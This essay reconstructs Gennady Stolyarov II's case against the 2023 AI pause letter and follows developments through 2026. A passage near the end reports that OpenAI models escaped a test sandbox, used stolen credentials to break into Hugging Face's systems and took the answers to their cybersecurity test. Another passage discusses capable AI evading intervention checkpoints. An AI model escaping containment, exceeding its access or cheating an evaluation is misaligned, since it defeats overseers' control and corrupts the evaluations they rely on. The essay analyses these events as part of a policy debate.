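# Gennady Stolyarov II's arguments against the 2023 AI pause open letter

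## The March 2023 letter and Stolyarov's views before it

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" in March 2023. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. Training means producing an AI model from data, as distinct from using or refining a finished one. Gennady Stolyarov II was among the letter's opponents. He is an American writer and actuary who chairs the U.S. Transhumanist Party, a small party that wants science and technology to lengthen human life. His reported objections concern lost benefits, enforcement and concentration of power. He had by then been speaking and writing about the dangers of AI for six years, and much of that work bears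 on whether a pause is worthwhile.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, fills less than two pages. The signatories asked "all AI labs" to immediately pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months. They gave no measure of power, such as the amount of computation a training run uses, so a laboratory preparing a new model would have had to judge for itself whether the request applied. They also wrote that powerful systems should be developed only once there is good reason for confidence that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable, a test that could easily have extended the pause beyond six months.

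The pause was also to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. The signatories did not describe how outsiders would verify it. The closest they came was proposing that governments track large pools of computing power, which they listed among the institutions still to be built. If the laboratories could not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter has no deadline for that step and does not name the governments.

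During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a demanding standard. In a footnote the signatories cited as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, but those only require that systems pose no *unreasonable* safety risk, which is a good deal easier to show. Policymakers had a longer list of tasks:

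- new regulators dedicated to AI, and a system of audits and certification
- watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, and tools to trace leaked models
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general, and they encouraged work to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable. They said society could meanwhile enjoy a long "AI summer", using the systems it already had.

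The signatories wanted a pause mainly because, they wrote, laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They described current systems as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and asked whether people should let machines flood the media with falsehood, automate fulfilling jobs, or one day outnumber and replace humans. They did not want "unelected tech leaders" to settle such questions. OpenAI had said that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories answered that the point had come. As evidence that societies can stop a technology, they listed human cloning, changes to the human germline (the DNA that people pass to their children), experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics.

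Kahn (2023) reported on March 29 that over 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. By May 5 the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Other signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Three research scientists at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the chief executive of Stability AI also signed. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes nobody from OpenAI.

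### Stolyarov and his party

Stolyarov was born in Minsk in 1987, studied at Hillsdale College in Michigan and became an insurance regulator, working as lead actuary for property and casualty insurance at the Nevada Division of Insurance. Outside that job he is best known for *Death is Wrong* (2013), a children's book in which he presents death as an enemy and urges young readers to help defeat it with technology. Reviewers at Slate and Motherboard both called the book creepy, though the Motherboard reviewer added that Stolyarov might have a point.

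The book is a plain statement of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and the California Transhumanist Party still quotes his description of "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives examples of transhumanist goals ranging from new senses such as echolocation to indefinitely long lives. Stolyarov cares most about the last of these. He sees no upper bound to life extension, the medical and technical work of lengthening healthy life, and in 2020 he told WIRED Middle East that he hoped the limit on human lifespan would disappear within 20 to 30 years. He expects AI to help, and in a 2019 podcast he named it, along with nanotechnology, robotics and cellular repair, as an ingredient of radical life extension.

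Zoltan Istvan, a journalist and entrepreneur, founded the Transhumanist Party in October 2014 and ran for president under its name. Stolyarov took over as chairman on November 17, 2016, according to *Against Hypocrisy*, a blog post critical of the party. The party was tiny and his audience modest, so his case against the pause has to stand on its reasoning rather than his following. The New York Times put the party's membership at close to 880 in May 2018. The party passed 1,000 members that July, 704 of them eligible to vote in the United States, and claimed more than 1,600 by October 2019. Istvan received 95 write-in votes in 2016, and the party's 2020 candidate did not get onto the ballot in any state. Stolyarov's online magazine, The Rational Argumentator, had a wider reach, with 1,452,542 page views in the year to August 2019, though one reader can account for many page views.

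### AI in his talks and in the party platforms

Two months into the job, Stolyarov moderated the party's first expert panel, and the subject was AI. The questions, as The Rational Argumentator printed them in January 2017, were fairly open. Panelists had to say whether they were "genuinely concerned about existential risk stemming from AI" or thought such concerns overhyped, and also whether people overhype what AI can do. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.)

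In July, at FreedomFest, a libertarian conference in Las Vegas, Stolyarov argued against "AI-oriented doomsaying", in the words of a summary in The Rational Argumentator. He said capitalism would probably survive for at least several more decades because narrow AI, built for particular tasks, cannot take over jobs that need creative human judgment. In an interview the same day, he said that AI threatened neither humanity's existence nor many professions over a similar period. His argument about jobs depends on AI staying narrow, which the signatories disputed in 2023 when they wrote of systems competitive with people at general tasks.

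The party platforms are more mixed than the talks. Zoltan Istvan's campaign platform called for stronger government policies against existential risk and listed AI first among its examples, ahead of plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war. Under Stolyarov, the party adopted a new constitution with three permanent "core ideals". In the third, the party supports using science, technology and rational discourse to reduce existential risks, with no mention of government or AI. Because reducing such risks was still a core ideal, the party's chairman could hardly dismiss the signatories' subject as unimportant.

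The Nevada branch's platform is better evidence of Stolyarov's own views than the national one, which members voted on. The Nevada Transhumanist Party's *Constitution and Bylaws* makes him chief executive for as long as he likes and lets him amend the document at his sole discretion. The Nevada platform lists AI among the technologies the party supports. Its section on existential risk, added in June 2018, favours "every reasonable precaution" and identifies the responsible development of protective technologies as the strongest safeguard.

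In some cases, though, the Nevada party wants to stop people from building something before it does harm. It opposes deliberately engineering new pathogens that might escape a laboratory, and since August 2020 it has wanted to prevent even the development of weapons that choose to kill without a specific human command. Its position on pathogens closely matches one of the letter's precedents, the experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The party disagrees with the letter on another precedent, because it supports beneficial genetic modification of human beings. So Stolyarov had no objection in principle to halting a line of technical work, and his disagreement with the signatories had to be about whether large AI models belong in the same class as engineered pathogens.

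Another Nevada plank shows how he weighs the harm of delay. Treatments often take 10 to 15 years to win approval from the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, and the party would let patients buy them before approval. It estimates that this alone could bring indefinite life extension forward by more than a decade, and calls the present rule "morally unconscionable". Someone who reasons this way about medicines will also ask who would die while AI research is paused.

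### The 2022 essay

Stolyarov's fullest statement on AI risk before the letter came in "2022: The Year of the Great Filter", an essay in The Rational Argumentator mainly about the danger of nuclear war. He argued that the war in Ukraine had brought humanity closer to extinction than ever before. The Great Filter is a hypothetical barrier that destroys most civilisations before they can spread through space, proposed as one explanation for why nobody has found aliens. Stolyarov thought nuclear war in 2022 might be humanity's Great Filter and that, if people got through the year, no man-made danger would ever be as great again, and he gave ten reasons.

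The third is political. Stolyarov wrote that the world was on the verge of a "Transhuman Era" around 2015, before polarisation, the pandemic and the war derailed it. He argued that all three helped a "legacy ruling elite" whom new technology would make obsolete, and that its members used the crises to set ordinary people and innovators against each other. He did not say who belongs to this elite or give an example of what they did. It is plausible that incumbents benefit from a delay, but the essay gives no evidence that they exploited three such different crises to obtain one. The passage does show how he was likely to hear a call for a pause. The signatories feared power in the hands of technology executives, while Stolyarov feared the elite that technology had not yet displaced and thought any slowdown left it in charge.

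In his fifth reason, Stolyarov claimed that AI and nanotechnology will never pose the same existential risk as nuclear weapons. He argued that they work in more sophisticated ways, so a catastrophe involving them would require more steps, and people could intervene at each one. Future AI would be "smart" and therefore safer, he claimed, whereas nuclear weapons are "dumb" and hugely destructive. He was comparing the risks and did not say that AI poses none. In his ninth reason, he allowed for unforeseen consequences of future technologies, which he expected still other technologies to avert.

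Some arithmetic shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose a disaster requires ten steps in a row, and people have an even chance of stopping it at each one. If those chances are independent, the disaster happens about once in a thousand tries (0.5 to the tenth power). But if there is also a one-in-ten chance that a single problem defeats all ten checks, such as nobody understanding what the system is doing, the probability of disaster rises to about 10 percent. Adding ten more steps would hardly lower it, because the same problem would defeat those checks too.

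Complexity is a well-known source of shared weaknesses. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have accidents whatever their operators do. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that Perrow's theory covers systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Operators cannot make sense of such an accident as it happens. The paper applies the theory to AI and concludes that more complex AI components with broader roles make a system harder to understand and accidents more common. This is close to the reverse of what Stolyarov predicted.

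The standard case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which began when a relief valve stuck open. As *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) recounts, engineers had layered modification on modification, and the operators could not form an accurate picture of the reactor in real time. They could have intervened at many points if they had understood what was happening. Even picturing an accident as a chain of events may be misleading. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on systems safety, whose researchers trace accidents to combinations of factors rather than a sequence of causes. They find that accidents can happen when no component has failed, which leaves no obvious fault for anyone to spot.

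This does not completely refute Stolyarov's argument. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) describes a rival group of researchers, including Todd LaPorte and Karlene Roberts, who studied organisations that run hazardous technology and still avoid disaster. These organisations study every known failure and investigate near misses. Their record suggests that people can manage complexity, though the safety comes from people's discipline and not from the complexity. Perrow's second condition also leaves room for Stolyarov's argument, since a complicated process that unfolds slowly gives people time to work out what is wrong. Stolyarov made this point about climate change, which he considered a milder danger because it would unfold over decades, but he did not make it about AI.

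His comparison with nuclear weapons also has a problem. Even if a bomb is simple, a nuclear war happens only after leaders have refused to negotiate, escalated, misread one another and finally given orders, and in the essay he urges them to stop at some point along the way. By Stolyarov's own account, then, people had many chances to intervene in the world's most dangerous situation, and he feared they might not take them.

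Other writers have made arguments like his. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, call this the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument and reconstruct it from the popular press. According to the argument, an AI far more capable than people could threaten humanity only after people had built it, given up control of the resources it runs on, fully automated the economy, given it access to weapons, and tried and failed to switch it off. Each step is a chance to intervene, so humanity can prevent such a catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker's "don't build one" is the shortest version of the argument.

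Swoboda and colleagues accept that checkpoints exist but doubt that those coming after such a system is built would work, because it could earn its own money on financial markets and manipulate the people meant to restrain it. This counts against Stolyarov's claim that smart technology is safer technology. Intelligence makes a system safer only if its goals are compatible with ours; otherwise, it lets the system get past the checks. Stolyarov could correctly answer that no such system existed in 2022 or 2023, but safety would still depend mostly on the checkpoints before construction. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that the letter can itself be read as an attempt to use one of these.

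If they are right, the fifth reason in Stolyarov's essay does not support opposing a pause. Someone who expects many chances to stop a catastrophe can still favour taking an early one. To argue from the essay against the letter, he would have to show either that the later chances are good enough or that taking this one would do too much harm. His writing on medicine and ageing points to the second, because if AI is going to help cure ageing, delaying it by six months means that some people die who would otherwise have lived to see the cure.

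## Stolyarov's case against a pause in 2023

No known text or recording contains Stolyarov's reported objections to the pause. His posts on transhumanism in The Rational Argumentator go from Nevada's 2022 ballot questions to a January 2024 online discussion of technological unemployment, with nothing about the letter in between. He may have responded to the letter in a video, an interview or one of the party's online "Enlightenment Salons", but the date, audience and wording are unknown.

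Any account of his case must therefore be reconstructed from what he wrote and said at other times. Those sources include plenty of material on the harm of delay and a fair amount on the concentration of power. His earlier views on enforcement, if anything, favor the opposite position.

### The cost of delay

This argument has four premises: ageing and death are technical problems, AI will help to solve them, a pause would delay the solution, and the deaths in the meantime count against the pause. Stolyarov clearly held the first two. In 2014 he told BBC Future that essentially everyone is "sentenced to the death penalty", though most people have done nothing to deserve it. In *The United States Transhumanist Party and the Politics of Abundance*, a book chapter he made available in 2019, he blamed most of society's problems on a scarcity of material resources and time, and said his party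 wanted "accelerated development" of technologies that would end that scarcity. That December, in his *New Decade's Message for the 2020s*, he called for effective cures for every type of cancer by the end of the decade, "because, really, it is decades past time", a view that makes a further six-month delay hard to accept.

The third premise is much weaker, because the proposed pause was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the date on the letter, confirmed that systems already on the market could stay in use, so a laboratory could have kept using existing models to look for drugs. Stolyarov's own account of what holds life extension back also weakens the premise. BBC Future's interviewer summed up his view of death as a technological challenge waiting for enough money and manpower, and in 2019 he and his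 party suggested that even a few billion dollars could dramatically speed up the field. If lack of money is the main obstacle, six months without a larger language model should delay the field very little.

He could reply that general-purpose systems will matter far more to medicine than today's specialised tools, and that the pause would delay them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that can reason as broadly as people do, made a similar point. In *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023) wrote that about 130,000 people die every day from diseases related to ageing and that even a slightly superhuman AGI could greatly reduce the number. He also invoked the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which requires anyone proposing a restriction to count the opportunities lost as well as the direct costs.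 Stolyarov knew both men's views, having moderated a panel with them at RAAD Fest in San Diego in August 2017 that covered AI and existential risk, among other subjects.

But a pause would not cause the deaths Goertzel cited if the rest of his essay is right. He argued that large language models like GPT-4 cannot become AGI, and that a pause might even bring AGI closer by sending talented engineers to other approaches. In that case, it would not delay any cure that depends on AGI. To blame the pause for those deaths, Stolyarov would have to believe that larger language models are on the way to curing ageing, and therefore that they will soon be very powerful, which is what worried the signatories.

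An article in the libertarian magazine Reason also relied on the limits of current systems. GPT-4 could beat 90 percent of human test takers on the bar exam, but it was not the superintelligence that some transhumanists had long feared. This kind of argument gets weaker as models improve, while an argument from lives lost to delay gets stronger, because a more capable system could presumably do more for medicine. This is the main difference between Stolyarov's probable case and the other two. It also makes his position harder to defend against concerns about risk, since he cannot reassure people by pointing to the systems' limits.

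How large is the cost? The following calculation is an illustration, not Stolyarov's own. Let *D* be the number of deaths a year, *t* the length of the pause in years, *f* the share of deaths that a cure would prevent, and *g* the share of the pause that actually delays the cure. The pause then costs *D* × *t* × *f* × *g* lives. If *N* people are alive and the pause lowers the probability of extinction by *r*, it saves *N* × *r* lives on average. It breaks even when

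*r* = (*D* × *t* × *f* × *g*) / *N*.

About 62 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8.2 billion. On the assumptions most favourable to Stolyarov, the cure ends all death and a six-month pause delays it by a full six months, so 31 million more people die. The pause would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.38 percentage points, because extinction would kill about 265 times as many people. Less favourable assumptions lower this threshold quickly, while a longer pause raises it.

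| Assumptions | Lives lost to delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cure ends all death; six months' delay | 31 million | 0.38 |
| Cure ends deaths from ageing only (130,000 a day); six months' delay | 24 million | 0.29 |
| The same, but only half of the pause delays the cure | 12 million | 0.14 |
| The same, but only a tenth of the pause delays the cure | 2.4 million | 0.03 |
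| Cure ends all death; two years' delay | 124 million | 1.5 |

Whether a six-month pause could plausibly cut the risk of extinction by 0.38 percentage points depends on how high that risk is to begin with. Goertzel quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who allowed that building AGI might carry a 10 percent chance of death but pointed out that people will certainly die without it. Bach was comparing AGI with no AGI at all, and the signatories had not proposed giving it up. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, the pause would have to lower it to about 9.6 percent, which is not obviously unrealistic. Under the first set of assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should reject the pause even if it would remove the danger entirely. Stolyarov never gave an estimate. In his 2022 essay he claimed only that AI would never be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but a technology can be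 much safer than that and still carry a risk above 0.38 percent.

Stolyarov's best point here would have been that the pause could last for years, since six months was only the minimum. On the generous assumptions, each extra month would lead to another 5 million deaths, and the signatories did not estimate how much a month's delay would improve safety.

The calculation also leaves out people not yet born, whom transhumanists have particular reason to count. Including them would make the break-even figure far lower. *Transhumanism and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts transhumanists into five camps, from those who think the existential risk is low, such as Goertzel, to those who want to slow or stop advanced AI. The essay puts Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, in the last camp. Its argument is that an extinct species gains nothing from better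 minds or space travel. A transhumanist can therefore want to cure ageing and still support a pause.

### Whether anyone could enforce a pause

A common objection to a pause is that some developers or countries would keep training, so the rest would give something up without gaining any safety. Nothing in Stolyarov's dated writings applies this objection to AI, and he was optimistic about restraint in a harder case, nuclear weapons. In the *New Decade's Message* he wanted the world to halve its nuclear stockpiles by 2030, which he called "quite a modest goal" because countries had made deeper cuts before. In the 2022 essay he hoped for phased Russian disarmament, followed by a worldwide campaign. He also dismissed fear of China as "irrational panic" and expected trade to restrain its government. His remarks about China concerned war, and a country that avoids war may still race to build AI.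 Even so, the common warning that China would ignore a pause does not fit easily with his views.

He could fairly answer that warheads are easier to police because inspectors can count them, whereas a training run happens inside a building that looks like any other data centre. The signatories' proposed system for tracking computing power did not yet exist, and six months is not long to build one.

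The Future of Life Institute replied that the request covered "a very small pool" of work. Few organisations in early 2023 had the chips, money and staff to go beyond GPT-4, and a handful of laboratories is easier to watch than a whole industry. But the institute's staff also described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", while the signatories had written "more powerful". Size is easier to check than power, but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so a rival that wanted to comply could not have known exactly what the limit was.

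OpenAI, the leading developer, had given some sign that it might accept a limit. In a statement that the open letter quotes, it had said it might become important for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast the computing power used to create new models grows. Computing power can at least be measured, but OpenAI had not said when it would be ready for such an agreement.

In *Statement on the Open Letter on AI*, Nell Watson, one of the first signatories, cites treaties on nuclear tests, the ozone layer and acid rain, and suggests that "perhaps" AI governance could have similar successes with enough support. Those treaties succeeded, but they took years to negotiate. A closer precedent for the pause is the halt in nuclear testing that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in late 1958, before they had a treaty. France, which had made no such commitment, exploded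 its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A critic of the pause could point to both events, but the three main powers held off for almost three years, and the signatories were asking for six months.

A pause can also do some good without binding everyone. If the leading laboratories stop and the others are more than six months behind, nobody trains a system beyond GPT-4 during the pause, even if the others ignore it. But if a less careful developer is only two months behind, it takes the lead during the pause. The objection therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the leaders were and who was next.

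### Who would gain power

Stolyarov's suspicion of a "legacy ruling elite" in the 2022 essay was vague, but he had concrete experience of rules that worked against him. In 2021 he spoke for his party against a Nevada bill that made it harder for small parties to get on the ballot, and called its 2 percent threshold "essentially unattainable". The same year YouTube removed a recording of one of the party's salons and rejected the appeal, and the party condemned "unintelligent and unaccountable algorithms". In both cases an established organisation controlled access and a newcomer had no say. It would be natural for him to see licences and audits for AI the same way, as hurdles that only large companies can clear.

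A six-month pause at the level of GPT-4 would not have preserved the leaders' advantage, contrary to the simplest version of the worry. Every laboratory behind OpenAI could have kept training until it matched GPT-4, while OpenAI could not have trained a successor. OpenAI would have kept its product and customers, but its technical lead would have shrunk. Power would have spread a little, at least among companies rich enough to catch up.

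Exemptions are a more serious problem. The signatories did not discuss what would happen if a government imposed a moratorium on companies but exempted its own military or intelligence services, which outsiders would find hardest to inspect. Such a moratorium could leave the most capable systems with the people who already have the most coercive power, which is close to the outcome Stolyarov feared.

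The new regulators that the signatories wanted would outlast any pause. An agency that decides who may train a large model would have a lot of influence over the industry, and big companies would have good reason to seek its favor. Stolyarov is poorly placed to attack oversight in general, because he was a regulator himself. In 2020 he complained to The Markup, a news site, that the secrecy and complexity of insurers' pricing prevented drivers from knowing how to keep their rates low. Someone who wants outsiders to understand an insurer's algorithm should see the point of auditing a language model. He would have had a better argument against letting regulators block training than against letting them inspect it.

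Without a pause, power could also shift to the technology executives whom the signatories distrusted. They could end up with more control than any regulator if their company is the first to build a far more capable system. Goertzel shared some of this concern about OpenAI, but instead of a pause he wanted open, decentralised projects to move faster and overtake the big companies. That would help if small projects could afford to compete at the frontier, but otherwise a race favours whoever has the most computing power.

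The objections about enforcement and power are hard to combine in their strongest forms. If governments cannot stop anyone from training AI, they do not gain control of it by trying. Nor would a pause delay any cures, since every developer would carry on. All three objections can be true together only if some developers stop and others do not. Suppose American companies obey a moratorium while a foreign laboratory and a secret military programme continue. The companies contribute to medicine more slowly, power shifts towards the two remaining projects, and the risk of extinction falls very little. It might even rise if those two are less careful than the companies they overtake.

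This argument against a pause is coherent and probably the best one available to Stolyarov. A pause that nobody can enforce still binds the developers who keep their word, and they may be the ones everyone else would most like to see in the lead. In the calculation above, the delay would cause fewer than 31 million deaths because some of the work would continue, but *r* could be zero or negative, and then the pause would not justify any deaths. To make this argument convincing, Stolyarov would have had to name the likely holdouts and show that they were close behind and less careful. The signatories could reply that this is a reason to include those developers, which is why they asked for a pause that others could verify.

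### The signatories and their motives

It is unknown how Stolyarov described the signatories in 2023. Several of them owed their careers to the technology they wanted to slow down, so if he called them an old elite defending itself against new technology, the description fits badly.

Stolyarov's later defense of ranked-choice voting gives an idea of how he treats opponents. In his party's positions on that year's Nevada ballot questions, Stolyarov (2024) called opposition from both major parties "quite revealing" about what threatened their power. He then answered three of the opponents' claims. He wrote that the system would not confuse people, because they rank their preferences all the time. He added that a voter could rank as few as one candidate, and that everyone would still cast a single ballot. These answers don't depend on why the major parties opposed the measure, so the remark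 about their power adds nothing to them.

Goertzel firmly opposed the pause, but he thought most of the signatories were probably sincere, though some might want to slow down competitors while their own projects caught up. He was more critical of Elon Musk, who had warned that language models would destroy humanity and then pushed for his own generative AI project at Twitter. He also thought the Future of Life Institute, which had received $10 million from Musk, had always paid more attention to AI's dangers than to its benefits.

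If the worst of this is true, a signatory who wants time to catch up may break the pause in secret or press for a threshold that hurts only OpenAI, and both possibilities affect whether a pause would work. Motive also matters when the public has to take an expert's word for something, such as the claim that not even the builders can understand or reliably control these systems. A financial interest is a reason to look for confirmation from people without one, but it doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Opponents of the pause had interests as well. Goertzel ran SingularityNET and was building his own AGI system, and OpenAI, which according to Reason preferred to proceed cautiously rather than pause, had the most to lose from stopping.

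## What happened after the letter, 2023 to 2026

No general pause followed. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said while criticising the letter that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Google announced in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini, and reported in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Elon Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the date on the letter, and xAI released its first chatbot in November 2023.

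The Guardian (2023) interviewed Max Tegmark in September, when the six months were up. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom", and that "no company can pause alone". This is good evidence that the laboratories would not stop voluntarily, but much weaker evidence that nobody could enforce a pause, because no government tried. Tegmark was also relying on private conversations, in which an executive loses nothing by telling a campaigner that he would stop if his rivals did.

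Tegmark still counted the letter a success because it had made worry about AI respectable. He pointed to US Senate hearings and Britain's upcoming AI safety summit. In May, hundreds of executives and academics had signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that put the risks of AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Stolyarov had written a year earlier that AI would never be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Many people who build AI evidently disagreed, but their statement was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

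Tegmark also wanted governments to act on open models. Meta had recently released Llama 2, a language model that the public could download and adapt, and he told the newspaper that "dangerous technology should not be open source". Such a rule would leave the most capable models with the companies that built them, which supports Stolyarov's reported worry about concentration of power more than anything in the letter does.

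### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried again on October 22, 2025, after Silicon Valley "did not heed" its first call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The new letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was a broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 people had signed when Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* appeared. They were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. Musk had not signed, as Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted, and neither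 had Altman or Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

The new terms change the argument about lost benefits. The 2023 pause would have stopped the next generation of models, while the prohibition covers only superintelligence, which does not exist yet, but has no end date. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the institute's account that leading figures want controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education, not a general slowdown. Stolyarov would lose little from the prohibition if such tools can cure ageing, but he could lose all the benefits he hopes for if only superintelligence can.

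Stuart Russell, who signed both times, said the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That understates the proposal. The institute says nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so for now the requirement would stop the work as a ban would. The proposal also requires public support, which is not a safety measure.

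The institute also polled 2,000 American adults and reported that 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because a person can reject unregulated development, or have no opinion on it, without objecting to the race. Axios described the 64 percent as wanting an "immediate pause" on advanced AI, a stronger demand than the institute reported.

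Even with these problems, the poll is some evidence against Stolyarov's view that an old elite is holding back technology at the expense of ordinary people, because most ordinary people seem to want restrictions too. He could reply that the elite had turned them against innovators, as he argued in 2022, but then hardly any poll could count against his view.

The signatories did not say how anyone would enforce a prohibition. Researchers have since drafted an international agreement to do so, which they say might postpone superintelligence for decades. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a grim 2025 forecast about AI, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, then on the assumptions most favourable to Stolyarov, 620 million people would die during the extra ten years, and the delay would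 have to lower the risk of extinction by about 7.6 percentage points to offset those deaths. His argument about the harm of delay is much harder to dismiss against a ten-year delay than against a six-month pause.

### The Hugging Face breach and the July 2026 statement

OpenAI revealed in mid-2026 that two models had broken out of a closed test environment. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and the other was a stronger research system that it had not. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it to reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face noticed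 the break-in and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Only days later did OpenAI link it to its own tests.

Stolyarov had argued that a disaster involving AI would need many steps and that people could intervene at each one. In this case people did intervene, and the damage was limited. But the first barriers failed because the models were good at finding ways around them, which is fairly strong evidence against his claim that "smart" technology is safer. The people running the test were also not the ones who caught the problem. The breach is much weaker evidence about extinction, since the models were trying to get test answers and an ordinary company stopped them.

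On July 28, soon after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. "Pacing the Frontier" said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The signatories were particularly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause".

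This statement is the best evidence so far for the enforcement objection. The 2023 signatories had wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and three years later people inside the laboratories were saying that the means to manage a slowdown did not exist. But they probably would not have asked for those means if they thought them impossible to build. The statement therefore supports the view that a pause in 2023 would have been hard to police, but counts against the view that no pause could ever be policed. The laboratories also have an interest in a rule that binds them all, because it would protect each of them from being undercut.

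US officials had meanwhile found a way to hold some models back. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Officials restricted the release of finished models, which is far easier to observe than training, and they did so with few rules and little transparency. Stolyarov reportedly feared that a pause would concentrate power, but officials gained considerable discretion over AI without one.

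### OpenAI's two pauses and the Chinese models

OpenAI then paused some of its own work twice. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. In a November post titled "Managing frontier AI risk", OpenAI said it had taken a broader pause, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When it resumed, frontier training no longer had live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

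Tegmark's remark that no company can pause alone was therefore too strong, at least for short pauses. But OpenAI stopped for eleven days, when the signatories had asked for at least six months, and it chose when to stop and restart. One company's ability to halt its own training is little evidence that anyone could make every company do so, though a system that stops work within seconds would be useful to a government that wanted to enforce a pause.

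The obvious holdouts from a pause are in China, where laboratories now make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models are some months behind the American leaders, so a six-month pause that bound only American companies could let Chinese laboratories catch up or even take the lead. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The enforcement objection is stronger on this point than it was in 2023. Chinese laboratories took roughly a year to match GPT-4, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1's first preview. 2023 was therefore a better time than today to ask for a pause that did not depend on China's agreement.

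### Whom the new laws bind

No American state has imposed a moratorium on training. The states that have acted mostly require disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article "New York RAISE Act". California has required published frameworks and incident reports since January 2026. Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

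The revenue threshold partly addresses the worry about power. The Nevada ballot rules that Stolyarov fought burdened small parties, whereas New York's lawmakers put the burden on the biggest companies and left newcomers alone. Developers also don't need a regulator's permission to train a model. Because these laws give officials much less control than a moratorium would, they are a poor test of what a moratorium would do.

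They do little about the power that large companies already have. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to capability, because a laboratory with rich investors and no product could train a very powerful model and still fall below the threshold.

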